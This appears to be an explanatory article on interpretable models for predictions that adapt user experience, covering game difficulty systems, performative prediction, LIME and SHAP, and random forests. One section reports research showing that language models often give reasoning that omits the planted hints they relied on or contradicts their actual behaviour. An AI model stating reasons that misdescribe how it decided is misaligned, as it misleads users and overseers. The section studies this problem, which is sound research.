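# Interpretable Models for Predictions That Shape User Experience

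## How a prediction comes to decide what a user experiences

Many digital products change while people use them. A puzzle game gives an easier board to someone who keeps losing. A tutoring program picks the next exercise based on a student's earlier answers. A virtual reality headset slows the scene when sensor readings suggest nausea, a car display holds back a message while the driver is busy, and a social feed ranks one post above another. In each case, software predicts something about a person and uses the prediction to change what that person sees or can do. Such a change is called an adaptation.

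One proposal for such products is to make predictions with interpretable models, whose own structure lets a person follow how they reach a prediction. The usual examples are the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and the Bayesian belief network, a graph of variables joined by arrows, with probability tables that let software infer any variable from the others. If a game changes while someone is playing it, somebody should be able to find out why. Both examples are disputable, though, because many researchers class random forests as black boxes and people often misread Bayesian networks.

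### From recorded play to a changed level

In a hypothetical puzzle game, software logs each move, failure and pause. It reduces the log to a few features, which are the inputs to a model: how often the player has failed the current level, how long the player has been idle, and the input delay, which is the time between a touch and the game's response. The model uses these features to estimate the probability that the level is too hard for this player. If the probability is at least 0.65, the game makes the level easier.

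The player has now failed 4 times and been idle for 25 seconds. In case A the input delay is 40 milliseconds, so the game is responding promptly and an easier level is a sensible response. In case B the delay is 200 milliseconds, and the connection may be causing the failures, in which case an easier level would address the wrong problem.

Each step from prediction to experience depends on a choice someone made, starting with what "too hard" means. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026), a pilot study of player experience, separates objective difficulty, the player's probability of failing a task, from subjective difficulty, the player's own view of their performance, which researchers can only learn by asking. A model trained on recorded failures predicts objective difficulty, but a designer who tells players that a level "felt too hard" is making a claim about subjective difficulty. Very few studies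 have examined how the two relate.

The choice of features also affects what users experience. In *From Frustration to Fun*, McConnell and Zhao (2025) built a path-drawing puzzle game with inputs much like those above: solving time, attempts, backtracks, resets and near-solutions. Eighteen people played ten puzzles in each of three versions. Puzzles in the version that used only solving time had an average difficulty of 3.87 out of 10, compared with 5.53 in the version that used all the inputs, and players rated the solving-time version's puzzles as somewhat easy. The study is small, and the researchers set one time threshold for the whole group, so a better threshold might have narrowed the gap. Still, a model can't account for information missing from its inputs. Without a record of input delay, it would assign cases A and B the same probability.

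The model's work ends with the probability, and a designer usually decides how high is high enough. Suppose that easing a level for someone who would have managed does harm $c_e$, and leaving a stuck player stuck does harm $c_s$. Easing is the better bet when $p \cdot c_s \ge (1-p) \cdot c_e$, which means when

$$p \ge \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_s}.$$

A threshold of 0.65 therefore fits a designer who thinks an unnecessary easing is nearly twice as bad as a missed one (0.65/0.35 is about 1.9), provided the probabilities are accurate. Inspecting the model will not reveal that judgement. Separating a model that estimates from a rule that acts is the most widely used design in adaptive virtual reality, according to *From Adaptation to Intelligence* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 140 studies. In such a system, either the model or the rule may be readable while the other is not.

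Finally, even a good prediction achieves little if the game has no effective way to act on it. *Beyond Asking* (2026) describes a pipeline for a shooting game in which a bot plays each generated level and software edits the level until the measured difficulty is within 0.06 of a target. Neither faster enemy fire nor extra waves of enemies raised the difficulty above about 0.27. Upgrading the enemies to kinds that aim at the player's ship, stay on screen and take more hits did raise it further.

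### A commercial system, end to end

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, describe the whole chain in a live mobile game from the publisher Electronic Arts. It is a match-three game: players swap neighbouring items to line up three of one colour. At the start of every round the game requests a difficulty setting from a server, which looks at only two features, the player's level and the number of the current attempt. From past play the company knows what share of players stop playing for a week after winning or losing at each such point. The server's objective is the expected number of rounds the player will still play:

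$$R = w(1-c_W)R_W + (1-w)(1-c_L)R_L + 1$$

Here $w$ is the chance of winning the round, $c_W$ and $c_L$ are the quitting rates after a win and after a loss, and $R_W$ and $R_L$ are the expected numbers of further rounds starting from the next level and from another try at this one. The company solves this equation backwards from the end of the game. $R$ is linear in $w$, so the best win rate is always at one end of the range the designers allow. The server picks the easy end when $(1-c_W)R_W$ is larger than $(1-c_L)R_L$, and the hard end when it is smaller. It then produces the chosen win rate by selecting among 100 starting boards, whose win rates at one level ranged from 0.15 to 0.75.

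In controlled tests, the system raised the number of rounds played by between 4.4% and 7.9%, with no significant change in revenue from purchases. The model is very easy to read because it is little more than a table of quitting rates, but someone can understand it and still object to its purpose. If a player asked why a level had become easier, the accurate answer would be that players who lose at this point tend to leave and the company wants more rounds played, not that the player was struggling.

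### Predictions that change their own evidence

Electronic Arts kept collecting data after launch and used it to update the estimates, so the system was learning partly from players whose boards it had already chosen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this causal influence of a prediction on its own target performativity. The influence can make a prediction more accurate or less accurate. When a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, and the prominence brings it more clicks. A forecast of light traffic draws drivers to the road, which makes traffic heavier than predicted.

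The puzzle game is closer to the traffic forecast. The model predicts that the level is very likely too hard, the game makes it easier, and the player passes. The log now contains a player who failed four times, paused for a long time, and then passed. If engineers retrain the model on this log without recording that the level was made easier, the model will learn to predict that such players pass without help, and the game will stop helping them. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe the same pattern in hospitals, where a warning that a patient may be readmitted prompts follow-up care that prevents the readmission.

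Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey makes this precise. Ordinary machine learning measures a model's error on a fixed body of data. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ stands for the data that arise once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, the quantity that matters is the error on those data:

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A system can reduce its prediction error by learning, which means predicting people better as they currently are, or by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, predictions of who will pass would be very accurate if a game eased every level until nearly everyone passed. Retraining can also settle on a model that looks best on the data it produced, even though another model would do better once in use. High accuracy on live data is therefore weak evidence of learning. The obvious protection is a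 control group like the one Electronic Arts kept, whose boards came up at random.

### Who asks why

*Open Player Modeling* (Zhu and Seif El-Nasr, 2021) lists three groups who use models of players: analysts studying how a game works, designers tailoring its content, and increasingly the players themselves. It also describes three degrees of openness towards players. A game can show players its conclusion ("you are highly skilled, so the enemies are tougher"), it can also show how it reached that conclusion, or it can let players correct the model. Only the third would let the player in case B respond that the connection is slow. Zhu and Seif El-Nasr consider the vast majority of player models to be black boxes, which offer none of this openness.

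Mistakes like case B do happen. *Player-Centered AI for Automatic Game Personalization* (Zhu and Ontañón, 2020) recounts a player's story of getting lost in one area of the horror game *Silent Hill: Shattered Memories*. The game treated the long stay as a choice and supplied more content of the same kind. Time spent in an area was a feature that could reflect either choice or being lost, and the adaptation suited only the former.

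Designers tend to ask about levels more than about individual players. Xue and colleagues report that when the Electronic Arts server kept recommending an easier setting for one level, designers took it as a reason to lower that level's preset difficulty for everybody. Regulators are more concerned with transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation as sources of transparency duties for high-risk automated systems. The difficulty of a puzzle is unlikely to count as high-risk, though large social feeds have explanation duties of their own. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that where the law lets people contest a decision, an explanation has to contain claims that someone could check and find false.

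### What "interpretable" can mean

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black-box model as one that is too complicated for a person to follow or that its owner keeps secret. These two problems need different remedies, because publishing a secret model doesn't help people follow it if it is also too complicated. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's prediction that a separate method produces after training. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. Suppose the puzzle game displays the message "We made this easier because you failed four times". If the idle time, rather than the failures, pushed the probability past 0.65, the message is plausible but unfaithful. Rudin's argument against relying on post-hoc explanations starts from the fact that they can be unfaithful.

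"Interpretable" is a looser word, and Lipton distinguished three meanings of it. The strictest is simulatability, which means a person can work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. A decision tree with four questions about failures, idle time and delay would meet this standard, but a very deep tree might not, even though a person could still follow a single path through it quickly.

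Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation must have a meaning a person can grasp, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind. "Input delay in milliseconds" meets this requirement, but an unlabelled score from an earlier processing step does not. Lipton warned against relying on decomposability too heavily, because the meaning of one part can depend on the other parts of the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

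The last sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. This guarantee is useful to an engineer who retrains a game's model every week, but it is of almost no use to the player in case B.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the three properties as nested, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but the reverse does not hold. In their benchmark of interpretable methods, Billa and colleagues classify decision trees as simulatable, linear regression as decomposable, and nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past examples, as algorithmically transparent. Calling all of them "interpretable" is misleading, because they would give a puzzled player very different amounts of help.

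Random forests are hard to place in this scheme, since a person can read any one tree but not the average of hundreds. Li and colleagues list "less interpretable" among the weaknesses of forests. *BELLA* (2023) presents a method for explaining black boxes and uses a forest of 100 trees as one of them. But *Towards Real-time Customer Experience Prediction for Telecommunication Operators* (2015) used a forest to help a phone company look for the causes of its customers' bad experiences. The researchers modified the forest by choosing the features for each tree themselves instead of leaving the choice to chance.

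*Serious Games and AI* (2023) describes Bayesian hierarchical models, which are related to belief networks, as more interpretable than methods that assume nothing about the player. That judgement is about the models' structure, so readers may still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

*DL-DDA* (Ben Or, Kolomenkin and Shabat, 2021) describes a black-box model, a deep neural network, that set game difficulty at the games company Playtika. In a test on 200,000 players, the network outperformed rules that game designers had written by hand. This comparison doesn't show how an interpretable model trained on the same data would have performed.

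### Small decisions in very large numbers

Much of the argument for interpretable models comes from bail hearings and hospitals, where a single prediction can lead to someone losing their freedom or their life. In games, an unnecessarily easy level only makes play a little less satisfying, but the system makes far more decisions. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025), in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, analysed an experiment in a free mobile puzzle game with 330,000 players and 79 million rounds, roughly 240 rounds each. Every midnight the system counted the rounds each player in the treatment group had played in the past week. Anyone below 20 got boards on which matching colours were more likely to fall together, by 20% at first and by up to 100% for the least active. A system like this acts without a judge or doctor deciding first, and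 it makes too many decisions for anyone to review them individually.

Small changes can also increase revenue. Easier boards reduced purchases within the round because players had less need to buy help, but they kept people playing and raised total spending in both the short and long run.

Players often don't know that predictions are shaping their game. Xue and colleagues required their system to be invisible to players, reasoning that a visible concession spoils the sense of accomplishment. Zhu and Ontañón cite research from the 2010s in which more than half of Facebook users did not know that an algorithm personalised their feed. People can also notice that puzzles are getting harder without noticing that software is making predictions about them. McConnell and Zhao's players gave the full adaptive version 8.17 out of 10 for noticeable changes in difficulty, but a version that became one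 step harder after each puzzle, whatever the player did, scored 7.56, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Performativity distinguishes user-experience predictions from high-stakes ones less clearly, because both can change behaviour. Fybish and Susnjak note that a bank that charges a risky borrower more interest can bring about the default it predicted. But a loan may take years to go bad, while the effect of a game's adaptation is visible within a round, so the game can adapt again in the next.

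This affects how far the argument for interpretable models in bail and medicine applies here. Rudin addressed her paper mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, which she considers the two main reasons for needing an interpretable or explainable model. A puzzle game hardly involves high-stakes decisions, but its developer may still need to troubleshoot. In case B, a developer who finds that players on slow connections keep getting easier levels has to work out whether the fault is in the features, the model or the threshold.

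## Why explaining a black box afterwards may not be enough

A developer looking for the fault behind case B could keep the game's model, even if it is a neural network that nobody can follow, and run an explanation tool on it. The most popular tools work with any model and can give a short list of reasons within seconds. Rudin argues against relying on them. Some of her reasons apply to a puzzle game as much as to a courtroom, but others hardly apply to a game.

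### Rudin's argument

She argues that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, the developer could use it and discard the black box. So an explanation of a model that is too complicated to follow must give different outputs from that model in some cases.

An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the black box. An explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong for a tenth of cases, and someone reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them. Even when fidelity is high, the errors may fall on the cases a developer cares about. If 5% of players have slow connections, an explanation that is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else has 95% fidelity.

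An explanation may use different features from the model even when their outputs match. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would match the score's outputs well but misdescribe how COMPAS computes them. Similarly, if people with old phones fail more often in a game, the rule "players with old phones get easier levels" might fit a difficulty model that has no information about phones.

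An explanation can also be correct but not detailed enough to be useful. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. For one picture of a dog, Rudin shows that the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps don't show how the classifier uses the highlighted parts.

Rudin's last point is that developers have to troubleshoot both the original model and its explanation. If an explanation gives input delay no weight in case B, either the model ignores delay or the explanation fails to show that the model uses it. Rudin would prefer to call these approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which are more modest terms than "explanations".

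### Whether the argument reaches a puzzle game

Rudin limited her case to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and two of her other objections are about courts. The first is that judges have to combine a score with facts outside the database, such as the details of the crime, and they can't do so sensibly without knowing what the score already covers. The second is that clerks make typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so an error rate of 1% per input would put at least one mistake in more than half of all surveys. These objections don't carry over directly to a game, which has no judge and uses software to fill in the log. But the first still partly applies, because the player in case B knows that the connection is slow and can only use that knowledge if the game reveals that it ignored the connection.

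A wrong explanation does very little harm to a single player, but a game can give wrong explanations to many players. If a game gave a reason before each of the 79 million rounds that Ascarza and colleagues analysed, and one reason in ten was wrong, players would see 7.9 million wrong reasons. How much this matters depends on what players do with them. For example, a player who believes that failing brings easier boards may start failing on purpose.

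The troubleshooting argument doesn't depend on the stakes, so it applies in full. But a game developer, unlike a defendant, can query the model freely. They can enter case A, change the delay from 40 to 200 milliseconds, and compare the two probabilities. This gives an exact answer for that pair of inputs without a second model. It is harder to choose which of thousands of possible comparisons to make, and explanation tools may be useful for this even if they are sometimes wrong.

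### How LIME and SHAP assign credit

The two dominant methods for this kind of explanation both produce attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each feature raised or lowered one prediction. For example, suppose the puzzle game's model uses only failures and idle time, and its average prediction is 0.30. Given only that a player has failed 4 times, the expected prediction is 0.50. Given only that the player has been idle for 25 seconds, it is 0.40. Given both facts, the model predicts 0.72, and the game makes the level easier.

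Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. The software creates variants of the case by switching features off at random, runs the black box on each variant, and gives more weight to variants that are closer to the original. It then chooses the explanation $\xi(x)$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

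Here $f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate simple model (usually a linear one), $z$ is a variant of the original case, and $z'$ records which of its features are on. $D$ measures distance from that case, $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, typically by capping the number of features. The weights in the chosen linear model are the attributions.

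The puzzle game example has four variants: both features on, only failures on, only idle time on, or neither on. If LIME draws them equally often and halves a variant's weight for each feature switched off, the best-fitting linear model credits 0.28 to failures and 0.18 to idle time. It predicts 0.71 for this player, slightly below the true 0.72. The credit for failures also depends on the neighbourhood's size. It rises to 0.32 when the neighbourhood is very narrow and falls to 0.26 when it is very wide.

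SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. The software reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one moves the expected prediction, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of revealing | Credit to failures | Credit to idle time |
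|---|---|---|
| Failures first | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Idle time first | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.26 | 0.16 |

For a set $N$ of $M$ features, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

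Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the average prediction add up to the model's output (here, 0.30 + 0.26 + 0.16 = 0.72). Missingness means that an absent feature gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's attribution doesn't fall. With its usual settings, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both. Calculating SHAP values directly takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have over a million subsets, so software normally estimates the values by sampling or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model, such as trees.

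Neither method has to be perfect to help with debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of posts outside its training data. LIME's output for one post gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Someone who suspects such a problem can confirm it in the data without relying further on LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest that a team might choose a less accurate recommendation model because the more accurate one relies on features of clickbait, which could drive readers away.

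### Why two explanations of one prediction differ

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 usually ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about which features mattered most, in what order, or in which direction. The researchers then compared six methods on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and it was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. When data scientists and researchers had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses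 they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some of this is random noise, because LIME samples its variants and a second run may give a different answer. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found LIME between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling. SHAP was more sensitive to how engineers had stored the data. Patel kept the classifier fixed and grouped one continuous feature into bins, much as a game might log idle time as "10 to 30 seconds". This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of cases, yet in 45% to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed greatly while the class stayed the same. The order of the features barely changed. A designer can therefore rely more on the finding that failures mattered more than idle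 time than on an exact value such as "idle time added 16 points".

Other disagreements arise because the methods answer different questions, and both answers can be right. Suppose the game's model uses only failures and predicts 0.72 for the player in case B. Players on slow connections fail more, so the average prediction is 0.50 among players with a delay of 200 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 overall. Under the definition of $v(S)$ above, learning the delay first raises the expected prediction by 0.20, and learning it after the failures adds nothing. SHAP averages these two changes and credits delay with 0.10, although the model never uses it. Many SHAP programs simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, and they would give delay a credit of zero. The credit of 0.10 reflects a real link between slow connections and high predictions, while the credit of zero correctly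 shows that the model ignores delay. A developer who doesn't know which version the software computes could try to fix the wrong thing.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical guide to these methods, treats disagreement between them as informative only when they share a definition of a missing feature, a baseline and a way of varying the inputs. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have every desirable property. Better software therefore won't solve the problem, but a team can avoid much of the confusion by writing down which question it wants the explanation to answer.

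### Explanations that win trust for a bad model

Rudin's worry about explanations that use the wrong features has direct experimental support. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model to predict whether defendants would flee or reoffend on bail. It used race and gender, which law students had said such a model should never use, and left out previous jail terms and missed court dates, which they had said it should use. One explanation of the model replaced race and gender with jail terms and missed court dates, yet had a fidelity of 98.2%. The researchers asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw this explanation, 88% said yes, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself.

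The four groups had only about ten students each, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference is very large. The paper also includes a short proof that even perfect fidelity is no protection. If two features always have the same value, the model can use the forbidden one while the explanation uses the acceptable one, and the two will agree in every case. This result is stronger than Rudin's point about the wrong tenth, because testing on ordinary data would never expose the substitution. Letting people explore the model's behaviour separately by race and gender did seem to help, since only one of the six students who could do so trusted the model.

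Even accurate information about a model can lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds high, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The study showed 83 participants the model's predictions, along with only accurate information. One group saw just the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the first group did. No participant correctly described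 how the model worked.

These participants, who were judging bail and exam models, are better compared to a product team than to players, who lose little by wrongly trusting a puzzle game. The law students had to say whether they would deploy a model, and game studios make the same decision whenever they release one. A team that checks its difficulty model by looking at attractive charts could approve a model that eases levels for the wrong people. Longer explanations may make this more likely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and didn't assess its content.

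### How much of a model an explanation preserves

Selbæk and Hammer (2026) give the best quantitative reply to Rudin in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that an explanation that describes a model accurately should contain enough information to rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP, they plotted each feature's attributions against its values, averaged them into a curve, and added up the curves to predict new cases. They did the same for LIME after converting its weights to a comparable scale. They fitted only one constant, so a good score had to come from the explanations.

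They ran the test on four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Over 13 real datasets, the predictor built from SHAP recovered 79.8% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and the one built from LIME recovered 54.0%. LIME's figure rose to 76.2% when the researchers allowed its curves to be rescaled, which suggests that most of the information was present at the wrong scale. They also measured how well each predictor did on the real outcomes, using AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one:

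| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Interpretable additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The additive model learns one curve per feature directly from the outcomes and adds the curves up. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a team using a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

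The AUC figures cover only eight of the study's 13 real datasets, because AUC requires a yes-or-no outcome. Those eight concern breast tumours, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, biodegradable chemicals, spam, and red and white wine. The other five are for predicting quantities such as wind speed. The study used its nine synthetic datasets for other purposes, mainly to test what happens when features are correlated, and none of its datasets records people playing, learning or scrolling.

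The table also supports Rudin more than the conclusion suggests. The black boxes beat the additive model by 0.017, but the predictor rebuilt from SHAP showed none of that gain. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Explanations that add up one curve per feature can't show interactions, so they leave out what makes the black box more accurate.

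An interaction between features can change what a user sees. In the two-feature example, failures alone raise the prediction by 0.20 and idle time alone raises it by 0.10. These two effects would take it from 0.30 to 0.60, below the game's threshold of 0.65. The combination adds another 0.12, which takes the prediction past the threshold, so the game makes the level easier. SHAP splits this 0.12 equally between the two features, so a player who reads the attributions cannot tell that the combination made the difference.

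The test also measures average behaviour, so an explanation that is wrong only for the 5% of players on slow connections would lose few points. Teams may also find it hard to tell good explanations from bad ones with current scores. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six quality measures scored the damaged versions lower. Two common measures, which reward explanations for concentrating on few features, scored the intact version higher only about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers concede that their own measure doesn't address whether people can audit or contest a decision.

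Another reply is to leave the black box unexplained and check its results instead. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods without explanations, provided that other methods independently check the results. Controlled experiments provide an unusually good check for live products. Electronic Arts learned from its control group that its adaptation increased play, and the same test would have worked equally well for a neural network. But comparing averages would not have revealed a small group of players like the one in case B unless someone had thought to look at slow connections separately.

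### Reasons written by language models

A game could also ask a language model to write the message that the player sees, for example by turning a separate prediction model's attributions into sentences. The message can then be no more faithful than the attributions, but fluent writing may make it more convincing than it should be. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with forecasts of energy consumption. The researchers corrupted some of the input data, so that the forecasts were unreliable but the SHAP values still correctly described how the model had reached them. Judges recognised 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they saw the SHAP values, and 15% when they also saw a written narrative.

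In the other version, the language model makes the decision itself and gives its own reasons. These need testing like any other explanation, even though they look like direct reports of how it decided. One common test is to plant a hint in a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and that DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them, though less in models trained to reason at length before they answer.

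Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later ran the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public and found that acknowledgement rates varied widely, from 39.7% to 89.9%. For a product, where the acknowledgement appears may matter more. By a keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their working texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are usually the part that users read.

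Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think hint tests are becoming less useful because stronger models stop falling for the hints. They measured something else: whether a model's reason helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models descriptions of people drawn from tables, such as an employee who might resign, and asked for a prediction and a reason. Other language models then guessed what the first model would predict after one or two details changed, with and without seeing its reason. The score is

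$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where each $A$ is the share of correct guesses. If reasons raise the share from 70% to 79%, they have removed 30% of the errors, so the score is 0.30.

Every model scored above zero, between 0.11 and 0.37. The models' own reasons also helped more than reasons written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks. This is the best evidence so far that such reasons are worth showing, and it comes from data much like a game's log. But between 5% and 15% of the reasons led every observer to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed on course, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men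 and the women.

It is unclear whether larger models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw scores rise with size in both open model families they tested, but found no clear trend among commercial models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions the tests themselves. Many rely on the assumption that the same reasoning will lead to the same answer, but a language model can give different answers and reasons for the same input on different runs.

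Developers can at least check some reasons against the facts. For example, a recommendation assistant might say it passed over an option because the option's description lacked some fact. Rastogi (2026) studied this kind of reason in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* by adding the missing fact and asking again. In one group of three small models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, so the reason seemed to matter, but the effect did not recur in a second group. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the description already contained it. Software that compares the reason with the description could catch many of those errors before a user sees them.

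## Random forests: how they predict and how far they can be explained

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a separate program to explain a model can choose one whose reasons can be read directly. The simplest example is a decision tree, in which a short series of questions about a player leads to a stored prediction. A random forest, which averages many such trees, usually predicts better than a single tree, but each prediction has hundreds of sets of reasons instead of one.

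### Growing and reading one tree

Suppose the puzzle game's developer has records of 1,200 rounds, and players rated 480 of them, a share of 0.4, as too hard. The developer wants a tree that predicts these ratings from failures, idle time and input delay. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, describe the classic procedure, CART (short for classification and regression trees). It tries every feature with every possible cut-off and keeps the yes-or-no question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini index. For a group in which a share $p$ of the rounds were too hard, it is

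$$G = 2p(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all the rounds had the same rating and 0.5 when the group is evenly divided.

The index for all 1,200 rounds is 0.48. The question "Has the player failed four or more times?" separates 240 rounds, of which 80% were too hard, from 960 rounds, of which 30% were. The average index, weighted by group size, is then 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.40, a reduction of 0.08. Splitting at three or more failures would reduce it by only 0.04, so CART splits at four. It then splits each group in the same way, and stops when all the rounds in a group have the same rating or when another split would leave too few rounds on one side. The final groups are the tree's leaves, and each leaf's prediction is the share of its rounds that were too hard.

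To read a prediction, a person follows the answers from the top of the tree (the root) to a leaf. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) notes that this path is an explicit rule, so anyone can inspect both the tree and its individual predictions. People without statistical training can do this too. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) recalls showing a group of Colorado judges a large tree that predicted delays in criminal trials. One of its questions singled out a district with longer delays, and Breiman later overheard one judge tell another that he had known the people there were dragging their feet.

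Trees have two weaknesses that matter for a game. First, CART tends to favour features with many possible cut-offs, because there are more chances that one will fit the training data by luck. Input delay in milliseconds has hundreds of possible cut-offs, while the number of failures has perhaps ten, so a tree may split on delay even when delay does little to improve its predictions. Second, trees are unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2% or 3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error. If a game retrained its tree every week, a player could get a different reason for the same behaviour each week, without any improvement in accuracy.

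### From one tree to a forest

A random forest takes advantage of this instability. For each tree, the software draws a new sample of 1,200 rounds from the original 1,200, putting each round back after drawing it. Some rounds appear several times in this bootstrap sample, and about 37% don't appear at all. At every split, the software considers only a few randomly chosen features. In their experiments, Mairhöfer and colleagues used the common settings of 500 trees and a number of features per split equal to the square root of the total. The forest's prediction is the average of the trees' predictions.

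Averaging helps because different trees make different mistakes. If a tree's prediction for a given player varies from one training sample to another with variance $\sigma^2$, and the predictions of any two trees have correlation $\rho$, the average of $B$ trees has variance

$$\rho\,\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\,\sigma^2.$$

Adding trees shrinks only the second term. The random choices of rounds and features make the trees less alike, which lowers $\rho$ and so shrinks the first term. With a correlation of 0.3 and 500 trees, about 30% of a single tree's variance remains. The gain in accuracy depends on the data. In Breiman's comparison on ten data sets, the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% for breast tumours, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for diabetes.

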